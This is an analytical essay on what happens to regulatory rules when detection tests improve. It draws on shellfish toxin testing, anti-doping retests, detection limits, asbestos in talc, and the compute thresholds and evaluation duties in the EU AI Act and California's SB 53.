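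Britain's Food Standards Agency recommended closing the affected beds. A closed bed could reopen only after two clean tests a week apart. According to Hansard's *HC Deb 31 March 2004 vol 419 c1475W* (2004), about 60 of the 395 classified shellfish beds in England, Wales and Northern Ireland had been under temporary restrictions at some time since April 2001. Cocklers blamed the test. *MPs criticse FSA over cockle bed closures* reports that the positives appeared only after Weymouth took over the testing contract for English waters, and that a parliamentary committee said the agency had "inflicted very real and unnecessary damage" on the industry. The agency replied that it had to take precautions while the cause was uncertain.

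The cocklers had some evidence on their side. The agency asked Hugh Makin, an analytical biochemist, to inspect the three British laboratories that ran the test. For *An Audit of Methods & Procedures for Lipophilic DSP Toxin Analysis* (2003), Makin had each laboratory test portions of the same minced mussels. The mice showed similar symptoms in all three, but Weymouth considered the symptoms mild and reported a negative result, while Aberdeen and Belfast reported positive results. Chemical analysis later found no known toxin in the mussels. Earlier that summer, Aberdeen had tried a procedure agreed among the three laboratories, and three of the first 18 samples caused extreme reactions. Staff smelled ether, suspected that it was harming the mice, and went back to their old procedure.

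Makin found no evidence that a fault in the method explained the cockle results, and the Food Standards Agency's own solvent studies suggested that ether wasn't the cause. In another of the agency's studies, the cockle extract still affected mice that swallowed it, though less strongly than when it was injected. This made a harmless artefact less likely but didn't show any danger to people. The mouse deaths couldn't establish whether the agency had found a new poison or something irrelevant to people who eat cockles, and it was still commissioning studies of the extract three years after the first closures (Food Standards Agency, *Agency's Programme of Work to Investigate Issues Associated with Atypical Responses*, 2004).

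### The change to chemical tests

The new reference method for lipophilic toxins separates the compounds in an extract by liquid chromatography and identifies each with a mass spectrometer. Related toxins differ in strength, so the laboratory multiplies the amount of each by a toxicity factor and adds up the results. For azaspiracids, the factors are 1 for the first form, 1.8 for the second and 1.4 for the third. Mussels with 50, 40 and 20 µg/kg of the three forms would therefore count as

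50 × 1 + 40 × 1.8 + 20 × 1.4 = 150 µg/kg

which is just within the limit of 160. EFSA took these factors from experiments in which scientists injected the toxins into mice, because it had too little data on mice that swallowed them. The chemical test still depends on mouse experiments, although laboratories no longer need a mouse for every sample.

The EU made the change in stages, and much more slowly for paralytic toxins:

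| Stage | Lipophilic toxins | Paralytic toxins |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical method becomes an accepted alternative | Allowed in principle before 2011, but none had passed a study in several laboratories | 2006 |
| Chemical method becomes the reference method | 1 July 2011 | 1 January 2019 |
| Mouse test no longer allowed for routine checks | After 31 December 2014 | 13 October 2021 |

The reference method for paralytic toxins changed in two steps, so accounts give different dates. *Application of Six Detection Methods for Analysis of Paralytic Shellfish Toxins* (Turner, Tarnovius and colleagues, 2020) dates the new reference method to 2019. But at the end of 2020, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/627* (European Commission, 2019) still listed the mouse test as a recognised method. *A High Throughput Screening HPLC-FLD Method for Paralytic Shellfish Toxins* (Siracusa, Bacchiocchi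 and colleagues, 2022) describes the October 2021 amendment that replaced the mouse test with a chemical standard.

For lipophilic toxins, the Commission decided at the outset that the chemical method would settle any dispute over a result. From July 2011, national laboratories could keep using mice for three and a half years, and they could also use other methods that met set performance criteria. The dispute rule probably helped producers more than consumers during the transition. A producer whose mussels killed mice had a good reason to ask for a chemical test, but nobody was likely to challenge a pass, and with okadaic acid the main problem was that contaminated mussels passed the mouse test.

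Galicia, in north-western Spain, is one of the world's main mussel-growing regions. It ran both tests side by side from June 2011, and its laboratory received accreditation for the chemical method in February 2013, according to indosailor's *European Court ratifies adoption of chemical method for biotoxin detection* (2015), a news report on a blog. Running two tests costs more, but a region can then see how its own shellfish will fare under the new test before that test becomes binding.

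Spain meanwhile asked the EU's General Court to annul the change. The court's *Le Tribunal confirme que la méthode biologique de détection des biotoxines marines* (2015) summarises the dispute. Spain argued that the chemical test was slower and more expensive. Canneries set the price of Galician mussels, so growers couldn't pass on the cost and might test their own harvest less often. Laboratories also lacked reference materials for some of the toxins.

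The court rejected the case in February 2015, six weeks after the transition ended. It held that Spain had not shown the chemical test to be less reliable, that laboratories could calibrate for a missing toxin with a related one, and that Spain had ignored the savings from fewer false alarms. It added that keeping the mouse test would have endangered public health, so the Commission had to act without delay.

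### How often the tests disagreed

Bodero, Gerssen and colleagues (2018), in *A Strategy to Replace the Mouse Bioassay*, compared the mouse and chemical tests for lipophilic toxins on 35 shellfish samples from Chile, which still used the mouse test. Nineteen had failed the mouse test, but the chemical test found none of the 35 over the European limits. Most of the 19 contained yessotoxins, in amounts large enough to kill a mouse but legal in Europe. In every disagreement, the mouse test rejected shellfish that the chemical test would have passed. A Chilean institute had chosen the samples to include both passes and failures, so 19 in 35 does not estimate how often the tests disagree in routine work. The direction of disagreement also depends on the local toxins. Where okadaic acid is the main problem, EFSA's figures suggest that the mouse test more often passes shellfish it should reject.

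For paralytic toxins, Turner and colleagues tested 349 samples from Argentina, Chile, Mexico and Uruguay with up to six methods. The chemical reference method put 137 samples above the limit of 800 µg/kg. Mouse tests detected no toxin in 80 samples, and the chemical method generally found little or none in them either. But it measured more than 1,000 µg/kg in five of the 80, all Argentine mussels and scallops, and other methods confirmed these high readings. Turner and colleagues suspect a problem with the original mouse tests or changes in the toxins during storage and transport.

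Where both tests gave a figure, the mouse reading was usually higher, on average 3.9 times the chemical one. That average exaggerates the usual gap because a few very high ratios can pull it up. One likely reason for the higher mouse readings is that the procedure boils the shellfish in acid, which can turn weaker paralytic toxins into stronger ones before the injection. The difference between the mouse and the chemical reference method was not statistically significant among the 57 samples measured by five methods, but it was in a larger set of 115.

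### Keeping the number or converting it

A regulator who changes the test can keep the old number or convert it so that roughly the same products fail. If the old test reads k times as high as the new one, the conversion is

new limit = old limit ÷ k

Dividing the paralytic limit of 800 µg/kg by Turner and colleagues' average ratio of 3.9 would lower it to about 205. A ratio of 1 would leave it at 800. The data are compatible with a wide range of values in between, and the right one depends on the mix of toxins, which differs between coasts. Using a single ratio everywhere would make the rule stricter than before in some places and looser in others. Gluten tests have the same problem with different grains, and AI test suites may have it when their developers revise them.

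The mouse test for lipophilic toxins gives only a pass or a fail, so there is no ratio to use. One can instead look for the concentration at which half the samples failed. For azaspiracids, 5% failed at 80 µg/kg and 95% at 160. If the failure rate rises symmetrically on a logarithmic scale, the halfway point is

√(80 × 160) = 113 µg/kg

| Toxin | Limit under the mouse test (µg/kg) | Chemical limit of about the same strictness | Limit under the chemical test |
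|---|---|---|---|
| Okadaic acid | 160 | Somewhat above 160 | 160 |
| Azaspiracids | 160 | About 113 | 160 |
| Yessotoxins | 1,000 | Below 1,000, at least in some tests | 3,750 |
| Paralytic toxins | 800 | Between about 205 and 800 | 800 |

When the EU replaced the mouse test with a chemical test, it kept the same numerical limit for every toxin group except yessotoxins. That tightened the rule for okadaic acid, because mussels with 200 µg/kg had a fair chance of passing the mouse test and now almost always fail. It loosened the rule for azaspiracids, because mussels with 140 µg/kg would probably have killed the mice and are now legal. Mussels with a mixture of toxins have also become easier to sell. A mouse received all the lipophilic toxins in one injection, but the chemical test compares each group with its own limit, so mussels with 150 µg/kg of okadaic acid and 150 µg/kg of azaspiracids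 pass.

In 2013, the EU replaced its old limit for yessotoxins with the amount that EFSA had calculated to be safe in a large portion. It didn't adopt EFSA's figure for okadaic acid, which was 45 µg/kg. Chemical tests can measure that amount, so the method is no longer an obstacle, but the cost to the industry may be. EFSA found that 32% of the samples that met the existing limit would have exceeded 45 µg/kg.

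### Toxins that a chemical test isn't looking for

In 1995 several people in the Netherlands fell ill after eating Irish mussels. The mussels killed mice but contained very little of any toxin then known. Chemists eventually isolated the cause and named it azaspiracid. A chemical test from 1995 would have passed those mussels, because such a test measures only the compounds the instrument is set to find. It would also have passed the British cockles, so the beds would have stayed open.

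Chemical tests can also miss known toxins. In Portugal, the routine test covers only six of the paralytic toxins that *Toxin Profile of Gymnodinium catenatum (Dinophyceae) from the Portuguese Coast* identified in a local alga. Laboratories had no reference materials for many of the others. Most of the untested toxins that chemists have studied are fairly weak, but mussels can contain enough of them to matter.

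The Commission accepted part of this argument in 2011. Its regulation requires laboratories to add newly discovered relatives of the listed toxins if they matter for public health, and it lets countries keep using mice for periodic checks of growing areas for "new or unknown marine toxins". These checks can catch a poison that persists for months but could easily miss one that comes and goes within a week, as the cockle positives often did.

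Bodero and colleagues propose screening every sample with living cells instead. Their test exposes mouse nerve-tumour cells to an extract of the sample and marks the sample as suspect if the cells' activity falls below 75% of normal. It marked all 19 Chilean samples that had killed mice as suspect, along with four of the 16 that hadn't. It marked only two of 110 Dutch mussel samples that were clean by chemical analysis. The cells respond to a broad range of toxins, but Bodero and colleagues expect the test to miss some samples with okadaic acid right at the limit.

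A laboratory would then run the chemical test on the suspect samples. This works well when the chemical test finds a known toxin. But three of the Chilean clam samples killed mice and harmed the cells, yet contained nothing the chemical test could identify. Bodero and colleagues think that something in this species of clam probably interferes with both biological tests, but they can't rule out an unknown toxin. A regulator with this result would have to choose, as the Food Standards Agency did with the cockles, between closing the bed and ignoring the screen.

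### Applying a new test to old samples

Anti-doping laboratories keep athletes' urine in freezers, so they can test old samples with new methods. The International Olympic Committee (IOC) stored samples from the 2008 Beijing and 2012 London Games and later retested many of them, mostly with methods that didn't exist when the athletes competed.

The most productive new methods tested for long-term metabolites, compounds that the body makes from a drug and excretes for weeks after the drug itself is gone. In 2012 chemists at Moscow's anti-doping laboratory, including its director, Grigory Rodchenkov, described one for Turinabol, a steroid that East Germany had given to its athletes. Chemists in Cologne found similar metabolites for another steroid, stanozolol. An athlete who stopped taking either drug a few weeks before the 2008 or 2012 Games could pass the tests used then but fail the new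 ones.

The retests led to sanctions against more than a hundred athletes. For London alone, the International Testing Agency counted 73 violations and 31 withdrawn medals. In men's 94 kg weightlifting, all three medallists were disqualified, and the gold went to the man who had finished fifth.

These athletes had broken an existing rule, since both steroids were banned well before 2008, and the new test only provided the evidence. Applying a new prohibition to old conduct is different. WADA banned the heart drug meldonium from January 2016, so an athlete whose London sample contained it had not broken the rules by taking it. In early 2016 it was harder to tell whether an athlete had taken the drug before or after the ban, because meldonium can stay in the body for months. WADA allowed tribunals to clear athletes with low concentrations who could have taken it before the ban.

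When a drug is banned in any amount, a more sensitive test doesn't change what the athlete was forbidden to do. Numerical limits are less simple. Mussels with 200 µg/kg of okadaic acid were over the limit in 2010 even if they had passed the mouse test, so a chemical retest would only reveal an existing violation. But if an inspector had cleared oat flour with a gluten test that read 13 and then retested it with one that read 80, the producer could fairly say that the rule had changed.

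The main objection to retesting is that athletes can no longer defend themselves. Contador had to explain a trace of clenbuterol within months and couldn't prove where it came from. After eight years, the supplement bottle is gone and teammates have forgotten what they ate. Defenders of retesting reply that athletes knew the drugs were banned and that the IOC would store their samples, and that a negative result never guaranteed immunity. They also point to the athletes who lost medals to dopers. This reply is convincing for Turinabol, which is unlikely to come from contaminated meat, but much weaker for clenbuterol, which can.

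The limitation period restricts how long an athlete can face a new case. The Code originally gave anti-doping organisations eight years to bring one. The 2015 edition extended this to ten, including for earlier violations if the eight years had not yet run out. Athletes who competed in Beijing could therefore face new cases until August 2018, and those who competed in London until the summer of 2022. A better test invented after those dates could still find a drug in a stored sample, but anti-doping organisations could not use the result to take away a medal.

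## When does better detection bring a rule closer to the risk?

Better detection brings a rule closer to the risk when the old method misses amounts above the risk level, the amount at which the harm the rule aims to prevent becomes unacceptable. The mouse test for okadaic acid often missed such amounts, so replacing it protected people who eat mussels. Under the Delaney Clause, chemists could eventually detect carcinogens far below the risk level, which extended the ban to traces too small to matter.

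### A model with one pollutant

Set the risk level at 1, in any unit, and suppose that the detection limit falls from 10 to 1 and then to 0.1. The samples vary widely. Their median is 0.1 and their logarithms follow a bell curve, with a geometric standard deviation of ten, so about two-thirds of them lie between 0.01 and 1. The share of samples above a limit L is

share above L = 1 − Φ(1 + log₁₀ L)

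where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 2.3% of samples above 10, 15.9% above 1 and 50% above 0.1.

A fixed-number rule keeps its limit at 10, while a best-available-method rule treats any detection as a violation. Each can make two kinds of error. A missed violation is a sample above the risk level that the rule allows, and a needless violation is a sample below the risk level that it forbids. For every 1,000 samples:

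| Rule | Violations | Missed | Needless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit fixed at 10, whatever the detection limit | 23 | 136 | 0 |
| Any detection counts, detection limit 10 | 23 | 136 | 0 |
| Any detection counts, detection limit 1 | 159 | 0 | 0 |
| Any detection counts, detection limit 0.1 | 500 | 0 | 341 |

Under the best-available-method rule, the first tenfold improvement in detection eliminates every error. The second adds 341 needless violations and prevents no further harm, because every harmful sample already counted as a violation.

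If missing a harmful sample is as bad as condemning a harmless one, the best-available-method rule becomes worse than the frozen rule once the detection limit falls below about 0.35. Few people would weigh these errors equally, though. At a detection limit of 0.1, the best-available-method rule produces 2.5 needless violations for each harmful sample that the frozen rule would miss, so it is still better if missing a harmful sample is more than 2.5 times as bad as condemning a harmless one. This is easy to believe for a shellfish poison but less so for a weedkiller.

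A limit avoids both errors if it falls as detection improves, until it reaches 1, and then stays there. The EU's screening-value test for banned veterinary drugs checks whether methods can detect levels that low.

The table ignores measurement error, which is a reason for laboratories to keep improving their methods after the legal limit stops changing. Currie's detection limit is 3.29 times the standard deviation of the noise, so a detection limit of 1 implies a standard deviation of 0.30, and a detection limit of 0.1 implies 0.03. If the legal limit is 1, a harmless sample containing 0.8 fails about one test in four with the older method and almost none with the newer one. In this model, a more sensitive method does damage only when the legal limit is lowered along with it.

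### When the risk level is uncertain or doesn't exist

The model assumes that the risk level is known, but estimates of it can change greatly, as when WHO's guideline for atrazine rose fifty-fold in 18 years. Suppose that regulators fix the limit at 1 and the true risk level turns out to be 0.1. Their limit allows 341 harmful samples in every 1,000, and a rule that followed detection down to 0.1 would catch all of them. If the true risk level is 10, the fixed limit causes 136 needless violations and the rule that followed detection causes 477. Following detection therefore protects people if toxicologists set the risk level too high, but it causes many more needless violations if they were right or too cautious.

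For some carcinogens, scientists have found no safe dose, and regulators often assume that harm is proportional to the amount. No violation is then entirely needless, since even a small trace does a little harm. But the samples with the most pollutant account for most of the harm. In the model, the share of all the pollutant that lies in samples above L is

share of pollutant above L = Φ(2.30 − 1 − log₁₀ L)

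where 2.30 is the natural logarithm of the tenfold spread.

| Limit | Samples in violation | Share of all the pollutant in those samples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3% | 62% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 99% |

Lowering the limit from 10 to 1 catches another 28% of the pollutant and adds 136 violations per 1,000 samples. Lowering it again to 0.1 catches less than 9% more and adds 341 violations, so each extra violation prevents about an eighth as much harm. This result depends heavily on the spread of the concentrations. If the geometric standard deviation were three instead of ten, the samples between 0.1 and 1 would contain about 70% of the pollutant, and the second step would matter more than the first.

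A legislature can restore a risk level to a rule by deciding how much risk to accept, as EPA did when it based its PCB criterion on one extra cancer in a million people. Congress made no such decision in the Delaney Clause, so the courts had no accepted level of risk at which to stop applying it.

For asbestos in talcum powder, detection has probably never come near such a point. Talc deposits often contain asbestos, which causes lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. *Nondetected*, a history of the subject (Rosner, Markowitz and Chowkwanyun, 2019), quotes Arthur Rohl's estimate that powder with 0.25% asbestos, the least that X-ray diffraction could then detect, contains about a billion fibres per milligram. If the count falls in proportion, powder with 0.01% still contains about 40 million fibres per milligram. In the early 1970s the US National Institute for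 Occupational Safety and Health argued that only exposure approaching zero would protect workers from cancer. If so, any plausible improvement in the test would have brought the rule closer to the risk.

Mixtures give another reason to measure below the risk level. If ten pollutants do the same kind of damage and each is present at 0.3, their combined dose is 3, although each is well below its own risk level of 1. A method with a detection limit of 1 would find nothing. Regulators can deal with this by adding up each concentration c as a fraction of its risk level R:

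c₁/R₁ + c₂/R₂ + … ≤ 1

This requires sensitive methods but doesn't forbid every trace, so a single pollutant at 0.3 is still legal. The EU's cap on total pesticides in drinking water is a cruder version because it counts a microgram of a weak pesticide the same as a microgram of a strong one.

### Rules about dose and rules about conduct

The model only fits rules about dose, which limit how much of something people or wildlife take in. An anti-doping rule is about conduct. A trace of steroid in a urine sample harms nobody, but it is evidence that the athlete took a banned drug, perhaps in a much larger amount some weeks earlier. There is no risk level for the detection limit to fall below, so a more sensitive test can keep bringing the rule closer to its aim.

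Drug-driving law in England and Wales has used both approaches since 2015. The Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Drug Driving (Specified Limits) (England and Wales) Regulations* (2014) says that driving above a limit is an offence in itself, so prosecutors don't have to prove that the drug impaired the driver. An expert panel had recommended limits for 15 drugs based on the risk to road safety, and the government accepted this approach for eight drugs with mainly medical uses. For eight mostly illegal drugs, including cocaine, cannabis and LSD, it set limits high enough to rule out accidental exposure, a solution much like WADA's reporting levels. The limit for cocaine is 10 µg per litre of blood.

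A driver with 15 µg of cocaine per litre might drive well. Convicting them could be needless if the law is only about road safety, but it serves a purpose if the law is also meant to deter drug use. Ministers described the aim as road safety, and critics could reasonably ask why traffic law should punish drug use that doesn't affect driving.

The main difficulty for conduct rules is that a detected substance can have an innocent source. Suppose that out of 100,000 athletes, 500 take a drug and 2,000 eat meat that contains it. An old test detects the drug in 200 of the users and 10 of the meat-eaters, so 95% of the positive tests come from users. A new test detects it in 400 users and 1,000 meat-eaters, so only 29% come from users. The new test catches twice as many users, but only 200 of its 1,190 additional positives are users. Before an authority lets every detection count, it needs to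 estimate the proportion of guilty people among those whom only the better test would find.

For a synthetic drug with no known innocent source, that proportion is close to 100%. For clenbuterol in a country with contaminated meat, or semicarbazide in crayfish, it may be very low, and an investigation is then more useful than a lower detection limit.

Some rules, such as the EU's ban on chloramphenicol, have both aims. That is a good reason to use one level for deciding whether food is legal and a lower one for starting an investigation. The Delaney Clause went wrong partly because it had the purpose of a dose rule but the absolute form of a conduct rule.

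### The case for keeping a rule stable

The comparison so far covers only errors about risk or guilt. Changing a rule also has costs, which economists have studied in their work on choosing between rules and standards. A driver can know in advance what a rule, such as a speed limit, forbids. Under a standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, a court decides afterwards what the driver should have done.

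Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argues that rules usually cost more to write, while standards cost more to interpret and apply. Rules are therefore the better choice for situations that arise often. Kaplow's later survey, *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997), gives the example of dry cleaners, who are numerous and too small to study the effects of their chemicals. It is cheaper for the government to specify safe disposal once than for each shop to work it out. A small gluten-free bakery is in much the same position, because it can buy a test kit named in a food standard but can't validate one of its own.

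A ban on "any detectable amount" is closer to a standard than a rule by Kaplow's definition, despite its strict wording, because the definition depends on how much content the law has before people act. A factory owner who reads the ban still doesn't know whether it forbids 1 ppt or 0.01 ppt, and the answer may change before the next inspection. A limit that names a method and gives a number is much more of a rule in this sense, and performance criteria lie in between.

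The usual objection to detailed rules is that they go out of date. Ehrlich and Posner (1974), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, made this argument early on, and Fon and Parisi, in *Codifications and the Optimal Specificity of Legal Rules*, later put it into a formal model. Lawmakers choose a degree of detail s to maximise

N × V(s) − F(s) − N × C(s)

where N is how often the law applies, V its value each time, F the cost of writing it and C the cost of each decision under it. More detail raises V and F and lowers C. The best degree of detail rises with N, because the cost of writing the law is spread over more decisions. It falls when circumstances change quickly, because extra detail then soon loses its value.

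Suppose that naming a test costs a government 1 million dollars in studies and hearings and saves 50 dollars in disputes per sample. With 10,000 samples a year, the government recovers its costs in two years, so naming the test is worthwhile only if the test stays useful for longer than that. With 100,000 samples a year, the government recovers its costs in about ten weeks. Laboratory tests are used often and change quickly, and Fon and Parisi find no general answer in their model when frequency of use and speed of change increase together.

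Their model implies that lawmakers should write less detail into law when it is hard to fit with existing law or takes long bargaining. By this reasoning, WADA can be specific about methods because it can change its technical documents quickly, while EPA should rely more on performance criteria because it can't make such changes quickly. EPA has not done so for PCBs.

Kaplow answers the objection that rules become obsolete by arguing that governments can revise them, and that heavily rule-governed fields such as tax and environmental law hardly change more slowly than court-made standards. That may be true of environmental law as a whole, but the PCB test shows how long one contested detail can last. This literature also has little evidence about test methods. Fon and Parisi found that the varying detail of the French, Italian and German civil codes was consistent with their predictions,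 but those codes govern matters such as contracts and inheritance, so the result applies to laboratories only by analogy.

People can obey a limit more easily if they know what it is. Kaplow notes that uncertainty can lead to excessive care when a small difference in conduct decides liability, although great uncertainty may lead to too little. A factory that expects the detection limit to fall from 1 to 0.1 may pay in advance for treatment down to 0.1, spending that is wasted under a dose rule with a risk level of 1.

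Fair notice matters less for deliberate doping. An athlete can know that steroids are forbidden without knowing how sensitive the laboratory's test is, and keeping that sensitivity secret may even make doping harder to conceal. Kaplow similarly notes that precise rules can make tax law easier to evade. But an athlete who has only eaten a contaminated steak had no notice that doing so could break the rule.

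Two identical samples should get the same verdict, and this is more likely when a rule names a method than when the result depends on which laboratory has the newest instrument. A named method can still consistently treat people unequally. R5, for example, gives different readings for equal amounts of barley and wheat gluten, so it treats oat producers differently depending on which of the two their oats contain.

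**Investment.** A water company that builds a treatment plant to last for decades wants the limit to last as long. Kaplow is unsympathetic to such claims. Suppose a plant costs 100 and earns 150 unless the government bans its product, and the chance of a ban is 50%. The expected return is 75, so nobody should build it. If the government promises full compensation, the investor earns 150 either way and builds it, and society on average spends 100 to get 75. Exempting old plants from a new limit, or freezing the limit to protect them, has a similar effect.

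This argument holds only if the legal change is desirable. If a better test detects discharges above the risk level, the old plant was doing harm, and Kaplow's reasoning even supports making its owner pay for past damage. But if the test detects only amounts below that level, the change destroys a useful investment without preventing any harm. Investors therefore have a good case against a tighter limit only when it falls below the risk level.

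**Comparable records.** In the model, the share of samples in violation rises from 2.3% to 50% as the detection limit falls from 10 to 0.1, although the pollution hasn't changed. On a plot of violations over time, this would look like a sharp rise in pollution. Europe's surge of nitrofuran findings in 2002 was a milder version of this problem. Regulators can avoid it by keeping the old method, but also by recording each concentration along with the detection limit, or by running both methods for a year or two. A statistician can then count how many new results would have exceeded the old detection limit. The need for comparable records is therefore a weak reason to refuse a new method, though it is a good reason to plan the change carefully.

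### Who gains from a better test?

Rosner and colleagues describe how the cosmetics industry came to control its own test for asbestos. In 1972 a chemist working for FDA examined 102 talc products by X-ray diffraction and found no detectable asbestos minerals in 59 of them. The next year FDA proposed that talc be at least 99.99% free of chrysotile, the most common form of asbestos, and at least 99.9% free of the other forms. Laboratories would check this with a polarising microscope.

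The manufacturers' trade association sent talc with known amounts of added asbestos to several laboratories and reported that the laboratories got strongly inconsistent results with FDA's method. It also complained that testing one sample could take half a day. FDA's own tests suggested that about two-thirds of talc samples would pass, but in March 1975 the agency postponed the rule until somebody developed an acceptable method.

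The association then adopted its own method, J4-1, which was reliable only down to 0.5%, 50 times the amount of chrysotile that FDA had proposed to allow. The association's standards committee considered stating a maximum of 0.5% but voted for the word "nondetected" instead. An employee of Pfizer, one of the manufacturers, objected privately that buyers would take this to mean that the talc contained no asbestos. When the association tested J4-1 in several laboratories, the Johnson & Johnson employee in charge reported that the method had not achieved its aims of accuracy, reliability and practicality. The industry was still using J4-1 in 2019.

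The association's criticisms of FDA's method may well have been valid, since inconsistent results are a serious defect in a test that can make a product illegal. But as with PCBs, the method that remained in use had similar faults and was less sensitive.

In 2022, Congress ordered FDA to require standard test methods for asbestos in talc cosmetics. FDA's *Testing Methods for Detecting and Identifying Asbestos in Talc-Containing Cosmetic Products; Withdrawal* (2025) records that the agency proposed a rule in December 2024, received 49 comments and withdrew it eleven months later. Some commenters wanted FDA's definition of asbestos to match other agencies' definitions. Others questioned whether FDA had the authority to treat a cosmetic with any amount of asbestos as illegal. FDA promised another proposal. The rule was probably harder to pass because it combined the choice of test with a ban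 on any asbestos, which gave anyone who objected to the ban a reason to attack the test as well.

Better measurement doesn't always meet this resistance. *Changing Approaches to Assessment of Environmental Inhalation Risk* examines how improved measurement affected the control of dangerous substances in air and finds a close link between science and policy in the case of asbestos.

Under a named-method rule, a company that passes the official test has little to gain from a more sensitive one, so a laboratory that develops one has few customers until the law changes. A company would gain from a new test that gives lower readings, as a producer of barley-contaminated oats would if Morinaga replaced R5.

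Performance criteria allow competition between methods, which encourages laboratories to develop cheaper and faster ones. They also allow companies to shop for a favourable result. Imagine a sample with a true content of 1.2, a legal limit of 1 and a test whose readings have a standard deviation of 20%. A single test passes the sample about 20% of the time. If the company can order three tests and submit the lowest result, its chance of passing is

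1 − 0.80³ = 0.49

A rule can prevent this by requiring the company to report every result, or by letting the authority choose the laboratory, as anti-doping organisations do. EPA's permit rule deals with a related excuse. If substances in the wastewater interfere with a sensitive test, a factory may use another approved method. But the burden of proof is on the factory, which benefits from a less sensitive test, to show that it made a reasonable effort to solve the problem, for instance by cleaning up or diluting the sample.

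A best-available-method rule rewards laboratories and instrument makers for every gain in sensitivity, whether or not the gain is useful. It also gives the people it regulates a strong reason to keep new methods from becoming official. EPA's permit rule has some of this effect when a factory must use the most sensitive approved method. Approving a better method immediately makes the test stricter, but nobody has a duty to develop one, as EPA assured commenters who worried that they might have to.

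The evidence for these incentives comes mostly from individual disputes, such as those over talc and PCBs, in which companies also had legitimate technical objections. It shows that industries resist methods that would cost them money, but not how often they succeed or which design reduces the problem most.

In principle, FDA's 1987 regulations for carcinogenic animal drugs have the best incentives of the rules described so far. The drug's maker has to supply the test, so the party with the most money at stake pays for a good method. The company has no reason to make the test more sensitive than the risk level requires, and a rule about dose doesn't need a more sensitive test.

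## How do AI laws and company frameworks say what must be measured?

AI developers supply most of the tests of their own models, much as the makers of carcinogenic animal drugs supply the tests for those drugs under FDA's 1987 regulations. But FDA calculates the concentration that a drug test must detect, and no agency does anything comparable for AI. The laws give a figure for the computing power used to train a model, but they and the companies' safety frameworks mostly describe its capabilities in words, and the developer chooses how to measure them.

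| Design | Example in AI | Operative words or practice |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-number rule | EU AI Act, Article 51 | Above 10²⁵ operations, a model "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities" |
| Fixed-number rule | California's SB 53 | "a quantity of computing power greater than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations" |
| Named-method rule | Anthropic's first safety framework, 2023 | Tests that the company specified in advance |
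| Best-available-method rule | EU AI Act, Article 55 | "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" |

Performance-criteria rules hardly exist yet, since the EU's code of practice asks for valid and reproducible tests but attaches no figures to either requirement.

### Computing power as a fixed number

A model's training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, so legislators used compute as a rough sign of ability. A developer whose model exceeds the EU figure must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce any risks that could affect the whole Union, and report serious incidents. California took its higher figure from a 2023 order by President Biden that President Trump later revoked.

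For the kind of model behind most chatbots, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. For each token, the chips perform about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

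6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8 × 10²⁵

That is nearly four times the EU figure but less than half of California's.

A developer can also work from hardware records. Suppose that 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, run for 90 days at 40% of their capacity:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 7.8 million seconds = 3.1 × 10²⁵

The Commission's 2025 guidelines accept either method if the developer believes the estimate is accurate to within 30%. Both laws also count later fine-tuning, and the EU counts the compute used to generate artificial training data. Whether a model near the threshold crosses it could still be disputed, but a 30% error is much smaller than the sixfold disagreement between gluten kits. A developer can also estimate compute before training begins, when there is no model to test.

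The weakness of the number is that the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that better training methods had halved it about every eight months. If that pace has continued since negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, the reduction over three years is

2^(36 ÷ 8) = 23-fold

An ability that took 10²⁵ operations then would take about 4 × 10²³ now, far below the threshold. This estimate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues put the halving time between 5 and 14 months, which gives a reduction of 6-fold to almost 150-fold. Their data also end in 2023 and measure how well models predict text, which is only loosely related to how well they can, say, break into a computer network.

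Training compute also leaves out the computing power a model uses when it answers. Many recent models reason at length before they answer, and letting them reason for longer can improve their results without further training. Developers can also train a small model on a large one's answers, which gives it much of the large model's ability for a fraction of the compute.

Meanwhile, developers have been spending more on training, so more models exceed the threshold. The research group Epoch AI had identified over 30 models above 10²⁵ operations by June 2025, whereas only a few of the largest had reached that level when negotiators chose the figure. As a result, a model of any given ability can now stay under the threshold more easily, but the threshold also covers models that are further behind the leading ones.

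Legislators should lower a compute threshold as training becomes more efficient if they want to catch every model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but raise it as the leading models advance if they want to catch only those. The AI Act leans toward the second aim, because it defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" what the most advanced models have shown. However, a dangerous model can remain dangerous after rivals overtake it.

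The Commission may change the EU figure by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member countries' governments object, normally within three months. The Act lists "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" as reasons to do so. In California, only the legislature can change the figure, but from January 2027 a state department must recommend each year whether to change it.

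The EU figure is also easier to depart from in individual cases because it creates only a presumption. A developer may argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may designate a model below it on other grounds, including test results and the number of users. California's figure is part of the definition of a frontier model, so a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations is outside the law regardless of its capabilities.

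### The duty to use the state of the art

Once a model is over the EU threshold, Article 55 requires its developer to evaluate it with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". It is hard for a protocol to be both standardised and state of the art, because a standards body needs years to agree on one, and by then researchers usually have newer methods. For example, EPA's wastewater tests are all standardised, but the one for PCBs is decades behind the state of the art.

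The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) adds some detail to the AI Act's requirements. It is voluntary, but a company that signs can use it to show that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, and Meta refused. The code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research and technology, beyond ordinary best practice. It calls for several kinds of evidence, such as question sets, longer practical tasks, attacks by expert testers and studies of how much a model helps people do something harmful.

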